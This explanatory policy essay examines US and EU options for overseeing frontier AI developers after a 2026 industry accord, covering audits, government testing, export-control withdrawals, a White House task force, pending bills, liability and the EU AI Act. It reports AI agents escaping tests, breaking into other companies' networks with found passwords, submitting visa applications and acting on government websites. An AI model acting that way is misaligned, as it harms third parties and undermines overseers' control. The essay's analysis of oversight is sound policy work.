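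A committee that reads audit reports would help directors prove that they had tried to meet their duty, even if the audit was as narrow as Larkfield's. The law therefore gives directors a strong reason to have a reporting system but a weaker one to make it thorough. If they hear a warning, consider it in good faith and release the model anyway, a court will rarely overrule them. The supplier whose payroll system Larkfield's agent entered could not sue over this duty, even if Larkfield were a public benefit corporation like Anthropic and OpenAI.

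A board can stop its company from releasing a model and can give a committee the same power, as OpenAI's has. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its safety and security committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, could join the full board in delaying a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring on terms that included the committee's power to halt a release. This power goes well beyond the accord. But the models that escaped in the summer of 2026 were still in testing, when the power to halt a release does little good. A committee can also respond only to the warnings that reach it.

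Directors at Meta may find it harder to use such a power, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and could replace directors who blocked a release he wanted. Directors with no financial ties to him might still hesitate to oppose him, even though they would count as independent by the usual rules. An auditor who reported to that committee would face the same difficulty indirectly.

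Directors can easily find advice about the accord, but much of it comes from firms that stand to sell the audits. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) write for the accounting firm EY about how boards can strengthen AI governance through more active oversight. EY sells audits, and its *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises its services for making AI accountable. Accountants know a great deal about auditing, so their advice may well be good. But a firm hoping to win the contract has little reason to tell a board that its money would be better spent on more safety engineers.

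## What the government can do and has done since the signing

An auditor can't widen a company's checks without the company's consent, and its directors may not want to widen them. But the government can correct an AI company, although Wheeler's argument assumes that nobody outside the company can make it check more. In June 2026, more than three months before the accord, the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It is less clear whether the government can correct companies reliably, and for reasons that they and the public know in advance.

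### The June order and voluntary testing

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary way for developers to show the government their models before release. The process has four steps:

1. Officials measure how good AI models are at hacking, using classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
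2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

These steps don't let the government block a release, and the order explicitly rules out using them to create a mandatory licence. If the NSA's testers found on the twentieth day that a model could break into hospital networks, they could tell the developer and help the hospitals fix their systems. If the developer still wanted to release the model, the government would have to persuade it not to or find another law to stop it.

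The order is also narrower than the accord. A model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, because the tests measure only hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, or the review could be too short to find the danger. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers, a drawback of government oversight that Wheeler's side would have to address.

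The Commerce Department had already been testing models by agreement. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST later announced a task force from several agencies to test models before the public could use them. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called the plan "a sharp reversal" of the White House's hands-off policy.

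CAISI's testing is a partial exception to Wheeler's premise that each company decides what its controls cover. Government testers don't work for the company and can look for dangers it left off its own list. They also examine the model itself, which the accord's auditors may never do. But a developer can stop cooperating at any time. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. If CAISI finds a serious weakness, the developer decides what to do about it, much as it would with an auditor's finding.

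The one part of the June order with legal force behind it tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. However, the main federal law against hacking generally applies only to people who meant to get in without permission, so a developer whose agent accidentally escaped from a test probably would not have broken it.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

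On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. These laws restrict which foreigners may receive sensitive goods and technology, and can apply even to foreigners in the United States. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the department cited national security and told the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans who used Fable 5, the version open to the public.

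The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. In a notice reproduced by software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

By then the government had also influenced the release of a rival's model. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a report by the risk-analysis firm RANE. OpenAI opposed making such a process "the long-term default", but thought cooperating was the best way to reach more customers.

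A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it sells something. No federal law requires permission to release an AI model, but a developer that had watched June's events would reasonably conclude that it should ask first, because the government might otherwise force it to withdraw the model overnight. If every developer asks first, the government is deciding which models come out, whatever the order's wording. Analysts call this de facto licensing. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) argues that the news about GPT-5.6 showed the administration had not merely singled Anthropic out.

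Think tanks from quite different political camps support the diagnosis. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours new technology, argues that the order was presented as setting up voluntary testing but created an involuntary system of advance approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the resulting framework "voluntary" in name only.

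The term "licensing" may still be a little too strong. The two cases came within two weeks, before officials had finished designing the framework, and in one the company agreed to a request. They show that the administration was prepared to intervene, but they are weak evidence of a settled system.

The government's legal authority is also less certain than its power. An article in Just Security argues that the administration would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress to create a mandatory licence, and that the courts would have quickly blocked one created by the order alone. The Commerce Department avoided this problem by basing its directive on export law. It lifted the directive after 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide whether that law allowed it.

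Export controls are also a poor tool for the kind of accident that led to the accord, because they govern who may receive a model. A company that keeps an unreleased model on its own servers, with only American staff working on it, has exported nothing, even if the model breaks out of a test and into someone else's network.

### Why power is different from oversight

If a town had no food-safety code, but its mayor could close any restaurant by cutting off its electricity, owners would try hard to please the mayor. Some would clean their kitchens if they thought the mayor cared about that, and others would donate to the mayor's campaign. Diners who saw a restaurant open would know that the mayor had no quarrel with its owner, but not whether its food was safe.

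AI developers were in a similar position in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* says the administration opposed regulation but influenced the industry through repeated interventions without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. It also raises the suspicion that officials weren't very worried about the model and were continuing a feud with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. That suspicion may be unfair, but if the government had published the level of hacking ability at which it would act, outsiders could have compared Fable 5 with it and judged for themselves.

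In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a law whose process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious interest in criticising the process that had just shut down its products, but its position is closer to Wheeler's than to self-regulation by companies.

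The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported, on the day officials reviewed it with the industry, that only a select group of companies would know the details. Two days later, Fortune reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the "trusted partners" were. Smaller AI companies were understandably unhappy about this. They can't design a model to stay below a threshold they haven't seen, and trusted partners get early access to the most powerful models. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials were still keeping the framework private.

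Some of this secrecy is sensible. A published hacking test could teach attackers something, and developers might train their models to do well on it without making them any safer. But those are reasons to keep the test questions secret, not the procedure, the deadlines or the appeals process.

Wheeler's premise that nobody outside a company can make it check more is therefore wrong about the government's power. An official who can take a product off the market can demand almost anything in return for leaving it there, including a wider audit. The premise holds up better as a claim about oversight. The government has published no standard that companies must meet, and the public can't find out whether officials asked for a wider audit or accepted the company's own account.

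RANE argues that restricting American models also carries risks, because it could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. Trump gave the same reason for resisting a slowdown. Unpredictable restrictions are probably more harmful than predictable ones, because a company can plan a launch around a 30-day review but not around a surprise letter.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced his AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on Sunday 4 October, five days after the signing. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as its leading figures. Clayton chairs the task force, and Ferguson is a vice chair, along with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defence department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

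Clayton and Ferguson know how to regulate companies. As SEC chairman during Trump's first term, Clayton oversaw the bodies that inspect financial auditors and discipline stockbrokers. Ferguson's agency can bring a case against a company that deceives its customers about safety. But these powers and this experience come from their other jobs. The Force itself is a group of officials the president assembled, and Congress has not given it the power to inspect or fine companies.

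Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). To satisfy Wheeler, the organisation would need a government supervisor, like the one that oversees the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, and the Force would need new legal authority to fill that role.

#### The visa applications

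The Force's first case came before its first official meeting. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model still in testing had submitted visa applications, and these applications prompted the Force's first "action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's four leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification, poor repairs or "a failure to take responsibility".

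Filling in a visa form is less serious than breaking into a network, but the case is useful because it affected the government itself. An official may have to spend time on an application from someone who doesn't exist. The accord's clause on hacking covers accessing "technical systems in unintended ways", which seems to include this. An auditor who examined only Anthropic's defences against break-ins could easily have missed it, since anyone can open a visa form without a password.

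The warning goes further than the accord, in which no company promised to tell the government about anything. The warning sets no deadline for notification and no penalty for delay. Still, the companies had seen in June what the administration could do to a product, so they had good reason to take the threat seriously.

It is harder to tell whether the threat changed anyone's conduct. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* had already reported on 9 October that the company's models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic had also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The public warning came the following week, so it can't have caused those steps, although officials may have pressed the company privately beforehand.

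A threat like this can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company can report only the incidents it has found, and Anthropic found its earlier break-ins only because it went back to look. If officials punish late reports but never check whether companies are looking, a company that searches carefully takes a bigger risk than one that doesn't search. An effective reporting rule would need to protect companies that report promptly and include a way to catch those that choose not to look.

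#### A charter and 120 days

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026) explains in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. Counting from the meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

The Force also commissioned a report on the risks of AI from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It will cover three areas:

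- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

The last of these is the closest to Wheeler's concern, because a report on accountability would almost have to address who checks the companies. Such a report would also take the government beyond the June order, whose tests measure only hacking. But advisers can only make recommendations, and according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

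Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's restrictions.

Michael's system could become the most useful addition to the accord, because it would restore the sharing of information about risks that Biden's pledges had included. If one company found that its agents could misuse a common type of password and told the government that day, officials could warn the other five companies before their agents did the same. The system would also give the government its own record of accidents to compare with what the companies' auditors had examined. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether reporting is compulsory and whether the public ever sees the totals.

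### The commitments of 3 December

The accord had no dates until the Force met the six companies on 3 December. Stan's account, published three days later, lists what each company committed to, based on a statement that the White House posted on X that evening:

| Due by | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team that monitors the safety of its models |
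| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of its board to meet and review compliance |

The pledges are still voluntary. According to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), the companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. The article does not mention a roadmap for chemical threats, the third danger the accord names.

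Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". This is fair, because deadlines make a breach visible. On 1 January a reporter can ask six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and any that have not will have missed the deadline.

The officials and the companies also used the occasion to respond to reports that an AI discovery might threaten older encryption methods. According to the White House, quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, they "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but the government gave this reassurance jointly with the companies whose discoveries had caused the alarm, which an independent regulator would probably avoid.

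Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, writes that the Force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, instead of dealing with each firm separately. This claim is doubtful and needs better evidence. Reuters does not mention it, although it quotes the White House statement on most of the other points. Faisal also applies the words "will aim" to all the commitments, while in the wording Reuters quotes they apply only to the board meeting.

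If true, this could save time, since a single warning would reach several companies at once. It would also bring in Microsoft, which helped found the forum but did not sign the accord. However, xAI and Nvidia were not members when researchers studied the 2023 pledges, so they would need to join or communicate with the Force directly. More seriously, if an industry body collected the companies' answers and passed on a common position, officials would find it harder to notice one firm doing less than the rest.

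### What the companies still decide

Wheeler objected that the companies could set the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December commitments commit each company to hiring an auditor by a deadline. For xAI, the White House lists SpaceX as the company making the commitments, which suggests that SpaceX's board will provide the committee.

By the end of December the companies are to announce a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that the models don't get into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". These critical areas have not yet been fully defined, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that draws on Semafor's reporting.

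How well Wheeler's criticism holds up will depend largely on who writes the definition. If the Force writes one that includes every model with internet access, even in testing, the companies will lose much of their freedom over scope without any new law. If each company writes its own, the phrase will add little to the accord. The word "unexpected" is no clearer than the accord's "unintended". If a company knows its agents sometimes get into other people's systems, it could hardly call another such case unexpected.

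The companies have kept even more control over the scale. They must have minimum standards, but these are "internal", and the published commitments do not specify how many people, how much testing or how low a failure rate would be enough. A company could meet the January deadline with a short document listing standards it already followed in November.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably use. A company could sign a contract in December for an audit of its current controls, then adopt stricter standards in January that the contract doesn't cover. Or it could find out from its auditor which standards it would pass before writing them. A careful company would avoid the problem by signing a December contract that requires the auditor to test whatever standards the company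 adopts in January.

The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by 31 January, but its auditor may have started only a few weeks earlier, so the directors will probably have little to read except the managers' own account. The Force's 120 days end less than two weeks after that date. Unless the Force extends them, it will have to advise on how the government should treat AI before it can know whether the accord's audits work.

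The companies must "announce" their roadmaps for controls, the first documents that the arrangement requires them to share with the public. Outsiders will be able to compare the six roadmaps and ask why one company plans to monitor its agents during testing and another does not. But the roadmaps contain only plans, and the companies can keep the audit reports, which contain results, private.

Larkfield, the hypothetical company whose agent used a supplier's password, could meet all of these commitments and still have the same break-in. It already had an internal team and an auditor. It could announce a roadmap for its 40 controls, adopt them as its minimum standards and show the directors that 38 had passed. Only an outside definition of the critical areas, or an early warning from another company, would have given it a reason to consider stray passwords.

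The commitments also come with no stated penalty. If a company has no auditor in January, the Force can criticise it in public, and the administration showed in the summer that it can do far more than that. But taking a model away from millions of customers because an auditor arrived three weeks late would be far too harsh. The government has few penalties between public criticism and a shutdown that would suit an ordinary failure to keep the accord.

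## Enforceable alternatives and the objections to them

A law could set penalties that suit the failure and are stronger than public criticism but milder than a shutdown. On 1 July 2026, three months before the accord, Wheeler suggested how to make such rules, after AI executives had offered to help write them.

### Wheeler's answer to the G7 offer

The executives made their offer on 17 June in Évian, France, over lunch with the G7 leaders. Trump attended with three members of his cabinet, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Hassabis proposed an international body for technical standards, led by the United States and supported by the leading developers. *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* reports that the body could change its standards every quarter as new risks became clear. Altman suggested a forum that would set global standards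 for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

The executives disagreed about who should have the technology. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to control access and isolate adversaries such as China, while Altman thought that once guardrails were in place, "we must err toward human liberty". The lunch produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

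Wheeler called the offer self-serving, because the companies mainly wanted to avoid a different set of rules in each country. But he thought this was a legitimate business concern, and his July article for Brookings urged governments to accept the offer if government and civil society took part in the standards process and the results were enforceable. He wrote that the outcome is "only a suggestion" if compliance is voluntary.

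Under his plan, industry and civil society would work out the standards together while governments oversaw the process. Audits would then compare each company's conduct with the standards. For the sanctions, Wheeler pointed to two precedents from finance:

- **The Financial Action Task Force**, which the G7 established in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Those that don't comply risk a place on a blacklist that makes banks wary of dealing with them.
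- **The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision** writes standards that include how much capital banks must hold. National regulators enforce them.

Central bankers founded the Basel Committee in 1974, though Wheeler credits the G7's leaders with creating it after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee had more than 30 years of practice before it wrote Basel III, the post-crisis rules he admires, and it still gave banks until 2019 to meet the main capital requirements in full. AI companies and governments would be starting with much less experience and time.

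Both precedents also depend on national governments for enforcement. The task force blacklists countries, not companies, and the Basel Committee can't punish a bank. An AI version would need an American regulator to act against an American company, so Wheeler's July plan doesn't work without something like the agency he and Baer called for in March.

Wheeler's proposed standards were mostly about competition. He wanted rules on whether AI companies let other developers connect to their models and use their computing power. A company could follow such rules while its agents broke into other people's networks. His plan is more useful as a way of making rules than as a set of safety rules, although the same process could produce a standard on what agents may do with passwords they find, for example.

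### Government testing before release

Microsoft, which stayed out of the accord, has since asked for much stricter rules. On 8 December 2026 its president, Brad Smith, called on Congress to make safety testing mandatory for the most advanced models. He said self-regulation "seldom sustains public trust" as a technology becomes more dangerous. Reuters' *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he wants a federal agency to have the legal authority to impose safety standards, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. He had called for a new agency and licences for AI models as early as 2023.

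Smith wants the law passed in the first half of 2027 and would let the government halt the release of a model it considers too dangerous, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*. He would also bar private companies from building AI applications designed to break encryption and from letting AI develop ever more capable AI with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight.

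Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) describes three layers of testing. The developer tests its own model, qualified outsiders assess it, and at the "true frontier" the government tests it for the most serious risks before release. The first two layers resemble the accord, but the third would take the final decision away from the developer.

The plan also includes penalties and restrictions short of a shutdown. The government could first ask for more information or further tests, then set conditions on how a company uses a model, and eventually restrict the company's access to computing power. If such a law had existed in June, officials could have asked Anthropic for extra safeguards before making it withdraw two models.

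Some of Microsoft's other recommendations would help with accidents that pre-release tests miss. Every AI agent would have an accountable owner and permissions limited to its task, and controls outside the model would enforce those limits. Larkfield's agent could still have found the supplier's password, but it could not have used it. Under Microsoft's proposal, companies would also have to report critical incidents and could share near misses with some legal protection. That protection would give them less reason to avoid looking for problems.

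Critics question Microsoft's motives. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, writes that the proposal "looks more like pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft can afford government testing more easily than a start-up can. But it wants the tests to apply only to the few most advanced models and to exempt open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, to spare smaller developers rules they couldn't meet.

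That exemption answers part of Endicott's charge but weakens the plan. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Dangerous open-weight models therefore most need a test before release.

#### The bill that one senator stopped

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He sought unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, although he expected Congress to be away until after the midterm elections.

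Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes what the bill would have done:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Developers of frontier models would give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

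Such a law would have taken away much of the freedom Wheeler complained about a few weeks later. For example, the board could have required every developer to monitor its agents during testing, whether or not the developer thought it necessary. The reporting deadlines would have helped less in a case like OpenAI's in July, because a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". The last complaint has some merit, since the bill didn't yet have a number when Warner asked the Senate to pass it. However, Cruz was himself negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks with John Thune, the Republican majority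 leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that those talks had stalled by that morning.

Cruz blocked only a shortcut, so the Senate can still pass the bill by an ordinary vote. Senators from both parties also support testing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing in a newspaper article the same day. His 2025 bill would have the Energy Department run the tests and fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published principles for AI regulation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

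### Making developers pay for harm

Pascal called for "robust legal liability" when he spoke to Rugaber and colleagues. This approach relies more on courts than on testers. If developers had to pay for damage they caused, the government would not need to know how to prevent it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that Larkfield's agents cause $500 million of damage to other businesses, an average of $5 million a year. If Larkfield has to pay for all of it, a control that removes the danger for $3 million a year saves it money. But if only one victim in five can trace the damage to Larkfield and prove its case, the company expects to pay $1 million a year and saves money by leaving the control out.

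How often victims win depends on the kind of liability. In a negligence case, the supplier whose payroll system the agent entered would have to show that Larkfield had failed to take reasonable care. Larkfield could reply that no developer had yet seen an agent use a stray password. Under strict liability, Larkfield would have to pay even if it had been careful, which makes the supplier's case much easier but could discourage useful products. Senate negotiators had considered putting a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hawley planned a separate bill on AI companies' liability.

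The main objections to liability are that it comes only after the harm and that a bankrupt developer can't pay. Compulsory insurance would help with both. An insurer that might have to pay $500 million would want to inspect Larkfield's controls first and would charge more if they were weak. It would also choose what to inspect, which the accord's auditors can't do. But insurers price risks from past losses, and there are few from AI agents.

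### The European Union's law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, already binds companies that sell general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025 their developers have had to document new models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

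On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Amendments that the EU finalised in 2026 delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI uses, such as sorting job applications, by 16 months, while its transparency rules took effect on schedule in August (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

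The Act is a compromise on scope. Developers assess their own models, but a code of practice they can follow to show compliance names four dangers they must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that ignored one would have to explain why to a regulator. The accord's auditors have no comparable list.

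The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, a gap that matters for the summer's break-ins. Its critics more often complain about the burden on companies. They can cite the EU's decision to postpone the high-risk duties as evidence that it wrote rules faster than companies and regulators could prepare for them.

### The alternatives compared

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who checks | What the company discloses | Sanction | How fast the rules can change |
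|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accord | Each company | An auditor the company chooses | Roadmaps for controls, but not audit reports | None stated | As soon as a company decides |
| Wheeler's July plan | Industry and civil society, with government oversight | Auditors | Left open | National regulators would enforce the standards | As fast as the participants can agree |
| Warner's blocked bill | A government board | The board, before release | Models and incidents, to the government | Enforcement of the board's standards | The board could revise its standards without a new law |
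| Microsoft's plan | A federal agency | The company, outside assessors and the government | Test access and critical incidents, to the government | From extra safeguards to a halted release | The agency could revise its standards without a new law |
| Liability | Courts, after harm | Victims' lawyers and experts | Evidence in lawsuits | Damages | Slowly, case by case |
| EU AI Act | The law and a code, with some choices left to companies | The company, and the AI Office if it chooses | A public summary of training data, and incidents to the AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal | Faster for the code than for the law |

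All five alternatives let someone outside the company decide that its checks were too narrow. They do less for public confidence, because most of the disclosure goes to officials. An American who doubts the government as much as the companies would want to see the test results, or at least a summary, and Congress would have to require their publication separately.

### Can the government do it?

Officials can't judge a frontier model unless they understand it, and people with that understanding can earn far more at the AI companies. Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department under Biden, said the administration had done "no hiring of experts" before it intervened in June, and he called the result "almost vibes-based" (Politico, quoted in The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation*, 2026). A poor government test could be worse than none, because customers would trust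 a model that had passed it.

But a regulator doesn't have to do all the work itself. The FDA mostly reviews trials that drug companies have paid for and run, and it can refuse a drug if the evidence is weak. An AI agency could likewise put the burden of proof on the developer. It would also have existing work to build on. Tanner and colleagues note that by May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the developers that had agreed to tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The government also knows things about weapons and codebreaking that it can't share with a private auditor.

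Reviewers still need to be skilled enough to recognise weak evidence, and Smith has urged the government to hire more people who are. The shortage is a good reason to begin with a few models and a few dangers, but incident reporting takes far fewer experts and shouldn't be delayed because of it.

Speed is a harder problem. A federal agency normally has to publish a draft rule, consider public comments and defend the final version in court, which often takes more than a year. Even the 45-day review in Warner's bill would take up about 40% of the usual time between major models, which Gomez and colleagues put at roughly 110 days.

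Congress could write the lasting duties into law, such as testing models and reporting accidents, and let a smaller body update the technical details. Hassabis's quarterly revisions show how fast the industry thinks those updates could be. But companies can write technical standards quickly because they have the experts, and a regulator that carefully examines each change will slow them down. If it approves every change within a week, the companies are writing their own rules again. Including civil society groups, as Wheeler proposes, would help only if they had the money and expertise to challenge the companies' drafts.

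### Who gains and who loses

Binding rules can protect the largest companies from competition. A $5 million round of tests would cost 0.005% of annual sales for a company with $100 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $50 million. Large companies can also afford lobbyists to shape the tests. Wheeler should take this objection seriously, since he and Baer consider concentrated power the central problem of AI.

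Congress could limit the rules to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to build. The threshold would need regular updates and could be too high. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's draft law would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. The harm from an agent that crippled one hospital's network might not reach either figure.

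Critics of government testing also fear that it would help China. Trump told reporters on the day of the signing that the AI race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place", as Rugaber and colleagues report. Critics argue that if Chinese developers don't have to wait for a government test, they will catch up while paperwork delays American companies, and the world will end up using models that no democracy has examined.

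If American developers were six months ahead, a 45-day review would shorten their lead in products that customers can buy by about a quarter. The lead would not shrink further with each new model, because the review would delay every release by the same 45 days while research continued. The United States could also make foreign companies take the same test before selling to Americans. Strict security rules might protect the American lead by making models harder to steal. The objection is more serious for rules that limit what companies may develop, such as Microsoft's proposed ban on unsupervised AI that improves itself, since a rival could pull ahead by ignoring them. Those rules would probably need an international agreement.

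### Political misuse

A government with the power to block AI models could also use it to punish companies it dislikes or reward donors. Cruz's worry about giving the Commerce Department too much authority is reasonable, because Warner's bill would have put the new board there and the department had made Anthropic withdraw its models in June. An adviser who works with major developers told Politico that the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells" for fear of retaliation.

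The administration has already practised what analysts call de facto licensing, without a law that limits it, so Congress could not prevent this abuse by passing nothing, as opponents of licensing sometimes imply. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, saw "a real need for a formal process". Smith complained in July that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, according to Stan's *Brad Smith* (2026).

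A well-written law could restrain officials as well as companies. It could list the dangers that justify blocking a model, require the agency to give written reasons, and let the release go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The company could appeal to a court, which might satisfy Cruz's wish for independent judges. A president who can dismiss the agency's leaders could still pressure them, but these safeguards would give a company in Anthropic's position more protection than it had in June. A law that gave officials broad powers and set no deadlines would make the problem worse.

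### What could grow out of the accord

The accord's signatories accepted that its steps may one day become law. The closest match in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would make the accord's third layer a legal requirement and add some of the public disclosure that the accord lacks. Whether it would address Wheeler's criticism depends on who writes the audit criteria.

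Wheeler's July plan could build on a different part of the accord, the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards. Government and civil society would have to join those meetings, and a regulator would have to enforce the standards. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, suggested a milder version on the day of the signing. He wanted the industry to work out which self-imposed rules it could accept, perhaps with some form of certification.

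Warner's bill would replace the accord's central idea, that companies set their own standards, with standards set by a public board. Microsoft's plan would keep the company's own tests and the outside assessors but give the government the final decision. Liability could develop alongside the accord. If all six companies hired auditors and a seventh did not, a lawyer could cite their practice as evidence that the seventh had been careless. The EU's law applies whatever happens to the accord.

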